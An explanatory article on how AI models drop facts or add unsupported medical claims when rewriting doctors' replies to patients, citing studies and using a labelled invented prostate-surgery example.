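# Information loss and hallucinated additions when AI models rewrite medical answers

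## What happens when a model rewrites a medical answer

A large language model, or model, is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write or rewrite text on instruction. Many hospitals now have models in the software their doctors use to answer patients' written questions. A doctor can write an answer and have the model make it warmer, plainer or shorter. The doctor's original answer is the source reply, and the model's version is the edited reply.

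Rewriting a medical answer should change how it reads but not its medical content. It can fail in two ways. Information loss occurs when the rewrite no longer conveys a medical fact that was in the original. A hallucinated addition is a medical claim in the rewrite that the original does not support, even if the claim is true.

Much of this writing passes through patient portals, the secure websites where patients message their clinics. *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026) reports that messages from patients rose 153% between 2020 and 2025, while office visits also rose. Doctors answer between other tasks and tend to keep their replies short. A short answer can be medically complete but sound curt or use words the patient doesn't know, which is partly why hospitals offer rewriting tools.

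### What the model receives and returns

A model rewriting a medical answer can receive up to three inputs: the patient's question, the source reply and an instruction. Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Collaboration*, used all three in an experiment on doctors' replies from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Their basic instruction was to revise the reply to "make it more empathetic while preserving its original meaning and writing style". In a stricter version, they forbade new medical facts, new advice, unprompted follow-up suggestions and false reassurance, and asked for a reply of roughly the original length.

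A commercial tool may give the model less information. Epic, an American company whose electronic record software many hospitals use, offers a rewriting feature called AI Text Assistant. According to *AI Text Assistant* (Nord, 2025), a guide for staff at the University of California, San Francisco, the clinician selects a passage, picks an action from a menu and reviews the new version. The clinician can accept it, apply another action or restore the original, and can hover over the new text to compare it with the old. The model receives the selected passage, a name and pronouns, but nothing else from the patient's chart. It apparently does not have the patient's question unless the selection includes it.

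When a model edits a doctor's reply, it writes the whole text again instead of changing only selected words, as a find-and-replace function does. It generates the new version a word or part of a word at a time, based on the original reply and the instruction. A fact from the original is kept only if the model reproduces it, and the model can add phrases that suit the tone but have no basis in what the doctor wrote. The finished text doesn't show which parts came from the doctor and which the model added. The clinician can compare the versions before sending, but the patient normally sees only the edited reply.

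Nord warns staff that the generated text may contain inaccuracies, which can be subtle. It also warns that actions that summarize or simplify may omit something the clinician considers pertinent.

### Warmer, plainer, shorter

Making doctors' answers warmer is the use of AI rewriting that researchers have studied most directly. The Mayo Clinic experiment was one such study. In a second, *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite about 100 medical answers, half from US government health websites and half from doctors on an online consultation service. They told the models to improve emotional tone, clarity and accessibility while keeping the medical content accurate.

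Rewriting greatly changed the answers' tone. A program that labels emotions in text found "caring" to be the dominant emotion in 7.8% of the original website answers and 76.5% of the rewrites by two of the models, Mixtral and Med-PaLM 2.

Barone and colleagues also had models answer the same questions from scratch, then scored how close each text came to the original answer in overall meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Rewrites averaged between 0.84 and 0.93, while answers from scratch mostly averaged between 0.78 and 0.85. This gap is expected, since a rewriting model is given the expert's answer. Barone and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not detect a wrong dose or a missing clinical detail, so a rewrite can score high and still leave out the information the patient most needed.

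Hospitals advertise AI rewriting most often as a way to put text into plain language. Epic (2025) lists revising letters, patient instructions and replies to patients into less technical language among its software's functions. Hackensack Meridian Health's *New AI Tools in Epic to Streamline Clinical Workflows* (2026), a notice to the hospital group's clinicians, gives simplifying clinical jargon for patients as an example of what AI Text Assistant does. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia has adopted the same tool for a related task, making clinical notes easier for families to follow. The hospital also wants it to reduce stigmatizing language, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CHOP goes live with Epic's generative AI text tool*.

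The third use is shortening text. Epic lists adjusting notes and correspondence for brevity and reading level, and Nord describes menu actions that summarize.

Each of these instructions can change the content in a different way. When asked to be warm, the model may add sentences. When asked to be brief, it has to leave something out, and the doctor has not told it which facts are expendable. Using plain language means replacing words, and the new word may have a broader or narrower meaning than the original. For example, if the doctor told a patient to avoid ibuprofen, changing the word to "painkillers" would also rule out paracetamol, which the doctor may not have meant to forbid.

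### The reverse arrangement

Most research on models and patient messages concerns a different task, in which the model writes the first draft and the clinician edits it. Epic sells this as a separate feature. According to WashU IT, the technology department of Washington University in St. Louis, the software there reads the patient's message and relevant parts of the medical record, then drafts a reply. *Less Typing and Forwarding, More Caring* (Snider, 2026), a presentation on one hospital's drafting tool, shows a prompt that reflects the model's larger role by telling it to act as an experienced healthcare provider in the department.

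The difference between drafting and rewriting matters because it determines who supplies the medical content. A model that drafts an answer supplies the content itself, and the clinician has to catch any errors, whereas a model that rewrites a clinician's answer has to leave the content intact. Luo and colleagues illustrate this with a patient who asks about riding a bicycle after the removal of his prostate. His doctor's answer is accurate but terse. A model that answers the question by itself produces a kinder message with factual errors, while a model that edits the doctor's answer keeps the recommendation and makes the message kinder. The example was chosen to make the case for editing, which does not always go so well.

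Barone and colleagues could not evaluate the answers Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote from scratch, because without clinical context it so often gave limited or incomplete ones. The model did not have this problem when it rewrote doctors' answers.

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 19% of US physicians reported using AI to draft replies to portal messages, up from 9% in 2024. But clinicians who have the tool often don't use its drafts. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 23 studies in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*. In the live pilots that reported a rate, clinicians used between 12% and 36% of the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, a study of 75 health professionals in New York, found a rate of 19.4%. The rate was much higher at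 a Dutch hospital, where clinicians used the draft as a template for 58% of messages (*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*).

*AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a study of the largest of these deployments, covering 983,154 first responses by 1,542 clinicians at Columbia University Irving Medical Center, which switched on Epic's drafting tool across the organization in December 2024. The tool's introduction was associated with an 8.6% increase in the time patients waited for an answer, although replies that clinicians wrote with its help went out 29.5% faster. Yesil points out that speed does not measure accuracy or safety.

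Rewriting is in live use at several large American hospitals in 2025 and 2026, but there are no comparable numbers for its scale. The American Medical Association did not ask about it separately. According to slides posted by the University of Texas System (2025), 374 Epic customers use generative AI, but that figure covers every kind of use. The hospitals that have announced AI Text Assistant do not say how many messages it has altered.

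### An example

The following exchange is invented, and later sections return to it. A man who has recently had prostate surgery asks his clinic about getting active again. He takes apixaban, a blood thinner. His doctor writes a source reply of 27 words:

> You can walk now. No cycling for six weeks. No ibuprofen while on apixaban. Call us if you see clots in your urine or cannot pass urine.

The doctor asks a model to make this warmer. The edited reply has 58 words:

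> I'm so glad you feel well enough to ask. Walking is fine now. Please hold off on cycling for a while, and avoid ibuprofen while you take apixaban. A little blood in the urine is normal. A cushioned seat will help when you ride again. Let's book a visit in two weeks. We are always here for you.

The rewrite keeps the permission to walk and the warning about ibuprofen. It also keeps the advice to stay off the bicycle, but changes "six weeks" to "for a while", which the patient could reasonably take to mean ten days. It leaves out the doctor's last sentence, so the patient no longer learns to call if he has clots in his urine or can't pass urine.

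The rewrite adds three pieces of medical content: that a little blood in the urine is normal, that a cushioned seat will help, and that the patient should come in after two weeks. Luo and colleagues found almost the same suggestion about a cushioned seat in one of their edited replies, where it counted as unnecessary advice. The opening and closing sentences are also new, but they express goodwill and make no medical claim.

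### Grounded and true

A claim in the edited reply is grounded if the source reply supports it. "Walking is fine now" is grounded because the doctor wrote "You can walk now". Nothing in the doctor's four sentences supports "A little blood in the urine is normal", so that claim is ungrounded.

Whether a claim is grounded doesn't depend on whether it is true. Some blood in the urine may well be normal for many men after prostate surgery, and a softer saddle is probably more comfortable, but both claims would still be ungrounded. If the doctor mistakenly wrote "six weeks" where the surgeon's plan called for twelve, an edited reply that kept the six weeks would be grounded but wrong. If the model happened to write "twelve weeks" instead, the reply would be right, but the figure would count as ungrounded.

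A true statement can still be a hallucinated addition, even one that the patient might welcome and the doctor might approve, such as the tip about the saddle. The message goes out in the doctor's name, so the patient will assume that the doctor considered each sentence with his case in mind. But nobody considered whether the sentence about blood applied to him. What is true for most men after this operation may not be true for one who takes a blood thinner, and the doctor may have left the subject out on purpose.

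The model also has little basis for judging what is true of a particular patient. Luo and colleagues used a model to classify the 163 patient questions in their experiment, and it labeled 149 as needing information from the patient's record, such as test results or treatment history. A model that receives only a question and a reply has none of this information except what those two texts mention. Luo and colleagues also say that answers models write from scratch may be medically sound and still differ from what the physician would have told the patient.

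The standard is also practical, because anyone can check whether a claim is grounded by comparing the two texts, whereas checking whether it is true takes medical knowledge and often the patient's chart.

However, the standard applies only to what the edited reply contains, so it doesn't catch omissions. "Please hold off on cycling for a while" is grounded, since a six-week ban does mean holding off for a while, but it leaves out the number of weeks, which the patient needed. An edited reply that said only "Walking is fine now" would also be fully grounded, even though it leaves out the cycling, the ibuprofen and both reasons to call.

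## Information loss: facts that disappear in the rewrite

A rewrite loses a medical fact when a reader can't learn that fact from the edited reply alone. Rewording doesn't count as a loss by itself, because a patient who reads "high blood pressure" where the doctor wrote "hypertension" learns the same thing. A missing fact counts as a loss even if it was unimportant or incorrect. Luo and colleagues use the term fact-recall for the share of the doctor's facts that remain after the edit.

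### Forms of loss

In the invented exchange about prostate surgery, the model deleted the doctor's last sentence. Other losses are harder to notice because the model keeps the subject but drops part of what the doctor said about it. The examples below are also invented.

| Form | The doctor writes | The model returns |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted fact | Call us if you see clots in your urine. | (nothing) |
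| Vague number | No cycling for six weeks. | Please hold off on cycling for a while. |
| Weakened urgency | Call us the same day if you cannot pass urine. | Do let us know if you cannot pass urine. |
| Lost condition or exception | You can drive once you stop the strong painkillers. | You can drive again. |
| Lost negation | Do not stop apixaban before your dental visit. | Stop apixaban before your dental visit. |
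| Lost hedge | The scan shows a possible infection. | The scan shows an infection. |

A rewrite loses information when it makes a number vague or softens a warning, even if the new sentence still agrees with the doctor's. The scoring rules in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025), a study of models that interpret medical records, count "antibiotic given" as an omission if the record specifies one gram of ceftriaxone every 24 hours.

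Dropping a condition, a negation or a hedge damages the meaning more than other omissions do, because the shorter sentence makes a claim the doctor never made. For example, if the doctor said the patient could drive only after finishing the painkillers, a rewrite without that condition tells the patient they can drive now. This is an alteration, and it counts as one loss and one addition.

In *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite 20 British guides to preparing and giving injectable medicines. The main users of these guides are nurses, not patients. The researchers prompted the model to make the text clearer without altering its content. Three intensive care pharmacists compared 153 subsections with the originals. At least one pharmacist found a clinically relevant omission in 20% of the subsections, a changed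 meaning in 12% and an addition in 5%.

The rewrites sometimes omitted a whole subsection and sometimes only the information about one of several doses. They also softened safety warnings or made a possible side effect sound probable. In one case, "hypotension" (low blood pressure) became "hypertension" (high blood pressure). At least one of the three pharmacists noticed an omission in 30 subsections, but all three did in only 8 of them, probably because omissions are easy to miss and experts disagree about which ones are relevant.

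### When a dropped detail matters

Simplifying a text always means leaving something out. In *PlainMedScale*, Brocai, Papagno and Ohta (2026) compared human-written medical texts at four levels of difficulty and concluded that whether an omission is acceptable depends on what the text is for. A reference work for doctors and a web page for parents need different facts about the same disease.

A doctor's reply is mainly meant to help a patient decide what to do, so one test of whether a missing detail matters is whether the patient would act differently if he knew it. Acting includes taking or stopping a drug, calling the clinic, staying at home and agreeing to a procedure. Suppose the doctor wrote that apixaban blocks a clotting protein called factor Xa, and also that the patient should stop taking it on 14 March. Cutting the mechanism is legitimate simplification because it doesn't change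 how he takes his tablets, but cutting the date could leave him taking them for weeks too long.

Other cases are harder to judge. "Apixaban makes you bleed more easily, and so does ibuprofen" also describes how drugs work, but it may make a patient hesitate to take aspirin, which his doctor didn't mention. Reassurance can look unnecessary too, but if the model cuts "some numbness around the scar is normal", the patient may spend a night in an emergency department unnecessarily. Replacing "your potassium is 4.1, which is normal" with "your potassium is normal" is harmless for most people, but not for someone who records the values for a specialist.

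The appendicitis texts in Brocai and colleagues' paper show the same difficulty in human writing. The professional version lists possible causes of a blocked appendix, including swollen lymphoid tissue, tumors and worms, and describes the disease's progression through gangrene to an abscess. In its passage on causes, Britain's National Health Service says that something often gets stuck in the appendix, such as undigested food or hard poo. Few readers would act differently if they knew about lymphoid tissue. But the passage also omits that an untreated appendix can rupture, which a simplified version from another publisher keeps. That fact matters to someone deciding whether to wait until morning, so the page would need to state it elsewhere.

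The test depends on information about the patient that the model doesn't have. Instructions can also lead a model to omit relevant facts. A prompt in *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025) lets the model drop sentences meant for scientists if their removal doesn't change how a reader understands the document, which leaves the model to select those sentences. Jones and colleagues misread earlier advice and told GPT-4 to remove the size of infusion bags. The pharmacists marked the missing volumes as clinically relevant omissions.

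Patients can't correct omissions because they don't see what is missing. In *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting*, patient representatives preferred a model's simplified reports to versions by human professionals on every measure, but both expert raters judged the human versions more complete.

A doctor's reply has an advantage over longer documents because the doctor has already chosen what to include. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) studies summaries of hospital records, where the main task is choosing what to include. It counts a sentence from the record as an omission only if its content belongs in the summary but does not appear there. Of the 2.9 million sentences in the records, 63.5% had no bearing on the clinician-written summary. A 27-word reply contains no such surplus, so the sensible default is to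 treat every fact in it as needed unless there is a stated reason to drop it.

### Facts that were never in the text

A rewrite can lose a fact only if the source contained it. In an error of omission, the medical advice itself fails to recommend something the patient needs. The doctor in the invented exchange did not tell the patient to call if he develops a fever. If the doctor should have, his reply contains an error of omission, but a rewrite that also leaves out this advice has not lost any information.

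Studies of answers that models write from scratch use similar terms, but they concern omissions rather than facts lost from an original. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) prompts an error-detecting model to look for missing information that the medical literature would recommend including. *MIRA* (2026) reports "severe underinformative simplification" in 35% of one medical model's answers and 8% of another's, in Chinese and English combined. These answers were not rewrites of a doctor's reply, so the figures do not measure loss in a rewrite.

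In *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Alqahtani, Al-Barakati and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of the same model to write discharge instructions for hospital patients, one with a 21-word instruction and the other with a detailed 587-word one. Each version wrote the discharge instructions from the rest of the patient's discharge summary, and the researchers compared them with the doctor's own. They defined omission as the absence of clinically salient information that was in the doctor's text and was "necessary for safe and effective patient care". This is narrower than information loss because it excludes missing facts that are less important.

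In one case, the doctor had instructed a patient to take less amlodipine, stop hydrochlorothiazide, stop atenolol because metoprolol had replaced it, take warfarin, and inject a second blood thinner until the warfarin took effect. The version trained on the short instruction omitted all the medications. The other version included metoprolol and both blood thinners but not the order to stop atenolol. Atenolol and metoprolol are both beta blockers, and a patient who still had atenolol at home could end up taking them together, which can slow the heart dangerously.

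Two physicians rated the safety of 40 pairs of these instructions. They judged 34 of the 40 from the model with the short instruction unsafe, and 2 of the 40 from the other. Those ratings cover every kind of error, and Alqahtani and colleagues picked their cases as illustrations, so the study doesn't show how often omissions occur. The model also was not given the doctor's instructions, whereas a model that rewrites a reply has the order to stop atenolol in its input, which makes leaving it out less excusable.

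### What models drop from medical research

Most measurements of loss come from a related task, simplifying the abstracts of medical papers for lay readers. In an early study, *INFOLOSSQA*, Trienes, Joseph and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simplify 104 abstracts of clinical trials. Two annotators with training in linguistics independently compared each original with its simplified version while imagining a patient who wanted to understand the trial. Whenever they found a loss that might matter to this patient, they wrote a question that the simplified text left open and answered it from the original. They wrote 1,000 question-answer pairs, about five per annotator for each abstract.

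GPT-4 had deleted the information in only 26% of the pairs. In the other 74%, the text still mentioned the point but had made it vague, which Trienes and colleagues call oversimplification. For example, one trial found that an exercise improved how well the lining of the arm's main artery worked. GPT-4 wrote that it improved "arm function", which a reader would take to mean strength or movement.

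About a third of the questions asked how the researchers had done something, a quarter asked what a general term referred to, and 17% asked how much or how many. The methods sections of the abstracts accounted for 42% of the pairs and the conclusions for 3.5%. Many of these losses are tolerable if judged by whether they affect what a patient does, since a patient rarely needs to know how a trial controlled for bias.

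Trienes and colleagues also tested whether models could find the losses. GPT-4 at least partly identified 32% of those the annotators had marked, and two open models identified about 20%. A program that split the original into small facts and checked each against the simplified text did better, at 43%, but it produced far more questions per abstract than people did. These models are old now, and the annotators agreed only moderately about which sentences had lost something, so some of the apparent misses may be differences of opinion about what matters.

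Newer models also omit a lot of information. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Prevalent knowledge omissions*, had six models from the spring of 2025 rewrite 100 abstracts for different reading levels and lengths. They counted the links each text drew between a disease and something related to it, such as a cause, symptom or drug. On average, the rewrites lost about half of these links and added about 10%. Even when told to make the text longer, the models dropped at least 32%.

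At least 40% of the lost links concerned causes and disease mechanisms, which patients can often do without. But about 24% concerned complications and risk factors and 18% concerned drugs, and this information could well change what a patient does. Chen and Wang used GPT-4 to extract and compare the links, with people checking samples, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Abstracts are also dense and written for researchers, so a model that drops half of an abstract will not necessarily drop half of a four-sentence reply.

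### Lost limits and lost hedges

Doctors and researchers limit their claims to certain patients, doses or periods, and they signal how sure they are. These qualifiers are short, and a sentence still reads well without them.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten models. Summarizing differs from rewriting, but one of their examples shows how a model can drop several details at once. A trial had found that a weekly dose of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. This summary omitted the dose, the period, the comparison with a placebo and the lack of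 effect on body mass index, and added a general claim of safety.

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the prompt. Claude models never did so in more than 20%. However, the measure is strict, because Peters and Chin-Yee also count a change from "was associated" to "is associated" as a broader claim, and few patients would act on that difference.

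In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) had three models rewrite hospital notes and reports in plain language for patients. They tracked 9,184 findings, each with a phrase such as "possible", "likely" or "no evidence of". The models mentioned only 33% to 48% of the findings. When they mentioned a finding, they kept its original degree of certainty in 34% to 39% of cases and turned it into a definite statement in 43% to 45%. Adding an instruction to keep hedges raised the share that kept the original certainty to between 43% and 48%.

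These figures probably overstate the problem. Du and colleagues searched the rewrites for the original medical terms and their listed synonyms, so a finding reworded in everyday language could count as missing. The results also cover more than hedges, because about a third of the phrases were plain denials.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, found lower rates using a different method. They had five models rewrite 800 single sentences from radiology reports, half of which contained a hedge, and had another model judge whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain than the original. When the models simplified a sentence for a patient, certainty shifted in 12.5% to 26.8% of cases. One paraphrase gave a lung disease as the explanation, although the radiologist had offered it only as a possibility. Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it,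 but Llama 3.3 70B did the reverse.

Bigger models did not reliably do better. The largest versions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still changed the certainty of about 19% to 27% of the radiology sentences they paraphrased. The errors also accumulated when a model paraphrased its own output. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five. This matters for tools like Epic's, which let a clinician rewrite text that has already been rewritten.

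## Hallucinated additions: claims the doctor never made

Models that drop a doctor's facts also insert claims the doctor didn't make. A hallucinated addition is a medical claim in the edited reply that a reader could not infer from the source reply. Alqahtani and colleagues define hallucination in discharge instructions in almost the same way, as clinical information that the reference text neither contains nor entails. A restated fact is not an addition, so if the doctor wrote "no cycling for six weeks", the rewrite may say "about a month and a half".

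Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *FaithBench* that researchers use "hallucination" in two ways. Some mean an untrue statement, and others mean a statement that departs from the text the model is working on. Work on rewriting uses the second meaning. Luo and colleagues measure unsupported additions with fact-precision, the share of facts in the edited reply that the source reply supports.

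Kind words alone don't count as additions, but friendly wording can easily introduce a new claim. For example, "You'll be back on your bike in no time" predicts a quick recovery.

### Kinds of addition

Most of the kinds of addition below match categories that two urologists used when they reviewed edited replies for Luo and colleagues. Unrequested follow-up was the most common category in that review. The examples are invented and continue the exchange about prostate surgery.

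| Kind | The model adds | What the patient might do |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | Aspirin is safe with apixaban. | Take aspirin and bleed more easily |
| True claim that does not fit this patient | A little blood in the urine is normal. | Ignore bleeding that his blood thinner has made worse |
| Unrequested advice or follow-up | Let's book a visit in two weeks. | Wait for an appointment that nobody has made |
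| Guess about his condition | Your tiredness is probably from the apixaban. | Stop the tablets and risk a clot |
| False reassurance | There is nothing to worry about. | Stay at home when he can't pass urine |
| Needless alarm | Cycling too early can cause permanent damage. | Go to an emergency department after one short ride |

These kinds overlap. The sentence about blood in the urine is also reassuring, and a guess about the cause of a symptom may also be false.

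A true claim that doesn't fit the patient is hard to catch because it would match a medical reference book. "Drink plenty of water" is ordinary advice after many operations, but it could harm a patient who has to limit fluids because of heart failure. The doctor may know about the heart failure even if it isn't in the model's input.

Luo and colleagues warn that unrequested follow-up can increase healthcare use and make patients anxious. It also commits the clinic to something the doctor didn't plan, and a patient may read an invitation to come in as a sign that something is wrong.

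False reassurance can delay care. *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a 'false alarm'*, a review of research on people who sought help for possible cancer symptoms, lists 15 publications in which reassurance from an earlier all-clear helped explain why patients delayed seeking help again. Those patients had at least received a diagnosis, but when a model adds "there is nothing to worry about", the reassurance isn't based on any examination.

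The wording of an addition can matter as much as its accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) argues that invented treatment instructions, warnings against a treatment and statements about urgency may be riskier than other factual errors. The paper concerns medical advice that models write from scratch. For example, a wrong instruction to skip tonight's tablet could affect the patient, whereas an error about where the prostate sits probably would not.

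### Alterations

Sometimes the model keeps the topic of a sentence but changes a fact. For example, it might change the doctor's "5 mg of apixaban twice a day" to "once a day". This alteration counts as both a loss and an addition, because the patient loses the right instruction and receives a wrong one.

*Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues, 2022) calls this substitution and separates it from insertion and deletion. In one example, a sentence about an animal shelter that houses 100 cats and 200 dogs is simplified to say 200 cats and 200 dogs. The line between substitution and insertion isn't always clear. In a medical example that the paper classes as an insertion, the original reported "no difference" in operating time or complication rates, but an early simplification model wrote that there was not enough evidence to tell whether an important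 difference existed. This could also count as a substitution, because the model replaced a result with an open question.

People can also disagree about alterations. When Devaraj and colleagues had people label sentence pairs from Wikipedia and news articles, agreement was 0.20 for substitutions, 0.43 for insertions and 0.64 for deletions, where 1 is perfect agreement. Substitutions were rare in this material, which may partly explain their low score.

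Changing one word can alter a patient's treatment. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected comments from ten physicians at the University of California, San Diego, on an Epic tool that uses GPT-4. The tool summarizes notes from a patient's record for the physician and does not rewrite replies to patients. One summary changed the stated severity of a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart.

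Kahl and colleagues give conflicting accounts of this error. In their discussion, they write that the summary replaced "moderate" with "severe". The physician they quote describes the reverse, a summary that changed the cardiology note's "severe" to "moderate". Overstating the disease could push a physician toward an unnecessary valve procedure, while understating it could delay a needed one.

In 147 sets of comments, the physicians reported missing information 46 times and hallucinated or erroneous information 5 times. Some of the missing facts, including one patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, were in notes the tool had summarized. Kahl and colleagues add that missing information is harder to detect than hallucinations, so the physicians may have overlooked more of it.

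These counts don't show how often either error occurs. The physicians chose what to comment on, and the tool used a 2023 version of GPT-4 that could handle only a few notes at a time. The tool was also summarizing, which requires leaving out most of the record.

### Invented diagnoses in real records

In 2025, a healthy man in his twenties in London was invited to a diabetic eye screening, although he didn't have diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reports that his record contained a summary by Annie, an Anima Health AI tool that helps medical practices process incoming documents. The summary listed type 2 diabetes, along with drugs and doses. It also recorded a hospital visit for chest pain and probable angina, but he had gone to hospital around that time with severe tonsillitis. The hospital's address was given as "456 Care Road" in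 "Health City".

A representative of the National Health Service (NHS) called the incident a "one-off case of human error". He said a member of staff had noticed the mistakes and begun to correct them, but was distracted and saved the original version. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such slips are "fairly inevitable" when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Nolan presumes the false diagnosis triggered the invitation. This fits the facts, but nobody has published the steps that would link the two.

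The only reported harm was that the man worried briefly and received an unnecessary invitation. He learned of the false entry because a nurse happened to question the diagnosis at a blood test the next day. If he had gone to hospital in an emergency, staff might have relied on the false angina diagnosis or the list of drugs.

Other cases involve AI scribes, which record a consultation and write a note about it. Dawood (2025), in *The double-edged sword*, describes one from his work as a trainee family doctor in London. The scribe wrote that he had told a patient to "continue their Prozac". He had not prescribed Prozac, nobody had mentioned it in the consultation, and it did not appear in the scribe's transcript. The error therefore arose when a model turned the transcript into a note, not from a misheard word. Rewriting a medical answer also involves turning one text into another.

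Scribes also alter facts. According to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, one patient's test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage seen in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told of a disease the test had not found. Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one.

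In Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), a patient describes getting a wrong diagnosis in an AI summary as "a very traumatising experience". The patient noticed the error because they work in healthcare, and many others would not have. Healthwatch, England's patient watchdog, received 44 accounts from people who chose to respond, so the accounts don't show how common such errors are. Healthwatch says nobody yet knows whether AI scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians who write their own notes.

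None of these tools was rewriting a doctor's reply. A model that does so has a short, finished text to follow, so it should be less likely to invent a disease. But the London case shows that an addition can cause harm even after a reviewer has spotted it.

### Additions that are true

A claim that the source text doesn't support can still be true. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) calls such claims "factual hallucinations". *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) found that more than 90% of the hallucinations by the best model at the time were false. Newer models store far more factual knowledge, so their additions are probably true more often.

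Bao and colleagues use a separate label, "benign", for additions that are true or reasonable and that a reader would accept or welcome. Model rankings depend on which additions are counted. In their set of difficult summaries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten models when only clearly unwanted additions counted, but tied for seventh when benign and questionable ones counted too. The annotators often disagreed about which additions were benign.

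Some additions are a legitimate part of rewriting. Devaraj and colleagues say that inserted text can be useful when it explains jargon, and *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025) treats adding definitions and context as part of the goal of simplification. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) allowed summaries for hospital patients to include general medical knowledge and advice that the source didn't contain, such as a reminder to take medications as prescribed.

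When a doctor's reply mentions apixaban, a model that writes "apixaban, a blood thinner" has added a harmless explanation. A model that writes "apixaban, which you take for your irregular heartbeat" is guessing about the patient, since doctors also prescribe the drug for clots in the legs or lungs. A strict count of departures from the doctor's text includes both as ungrounded, so someone still has to judge how much each one matters.

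Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Literal Summarization* that counting hallucinations strictly misrepresents how well models perform. They tested 100 clinical notes that a model had written from transcripts of consultations. A second model, told to accept only what the speakers had said explicitly, put the hallucination rate at 35%. When it could also accept reasonable medical inferences and look up medical terms, the rate fell to 9%, close to the 10% that human annotators found. Even under the looser rules, it had to reject any drug, dose or test without a basis in the transcript.

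Their argument is convincing for clinical notes but weaker for replies to patients. A note should turn a conversation into medical conclusions, so "likely peptic ulcer" may be a fair summary of burning stomach pain and frequent antacids. In a reply, the doctor has already decided which conclusions to give the patient. A rewrite that adds a diagnosis overrides that decision, even if the inference is reasonable.

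### A warning the doctor forgot

The hardest case for the definition is an addition that is both correct and important. Suppose the edited reply to the man who had prostate surgery adds "Please also call us if you develop a fever." Fever after an operation can be a sign of infection, and the doctor forgot to mention it. The sentence may be the most useful one in the message, but it is still a hallucinated addition because nothing in the source reply supports it. Luo and colleagues' stricter prompt, which bans new warnings and new advice, would also forbid it.

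One argument for the ban on additions is that the model's input doesn't include the patient's record, so the model can't distinguish between a doctor who forgot the fever warning, one who gave it by phone the day before and one who put different instructions on the discharge sheet. The model may add the fever warning for the same reason that it adds "a little blood in the urine is normal", which is that both are common in advice after this kind of surgery. An instruction that allows the helpful warning will therefore probably allow the dangerous reassurance too.

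The other argument is about responsibility, since nobody at the clinic has decided what temperature should worry this patient, whom he should call at night or what will happen when he does. Hegselmann and colleagues note that when doctors write something the available notes don't support, it usually isn't an error, because the doctor may know things that aren't in those notes. A model that adds a claim about a patient has no such knowledge.

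The MHRA, Britain's medical device regulator, makes a similar distinction for software that listens to consultations. Its guidance *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) treats adding medical recommendations as a different job from preparing a text. A tool that only summarizes a consultation or drafts a letter for a clinician to review is not a medical device, but a tool that its maker intends to suggest diagnoses, follow-up or treatment is one and must meet the rules for devices. The guidance doesn't discuss rewriting tools.

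A strong objection is that the patient is better off with the warning. If he has an infection, it doesn't matter to him who thought of the sentence, and an unnecessary phone call is a minor inconvenience. The doctor also reads the edited reply before sending it and can take responsibility for the warning by leaving it in. Pointing to other, worse additions doesn't fully answer this objection. But it depends on the doctor noticing the new sentence and thinking about it, which is easy to fail to do when the message is smooth and friendly.

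A better solution is for the model to leave the warning out of the reply and tell the doctor about the gap. A note beside the draft could read, "This reply doesn't mention fever. Add a warning?" The doctor can then check the record and decide, and the patient still gets the warning if he needs it. In Britain, a tool that makes such suggestions might well count as a medical device.

Evidence for this approach comes from a different task. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool that used a model to check their notes and alert them to possible mistakes. They made 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it and left out important patient education less often. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, which made the model.

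Alerts help only if clinicians act on them. In early testing, the tool raised too many red alerts about missing details of a patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same share as among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. The share fell to 20% after Penda made the tool more reliable and worked with staff to get them to use it.

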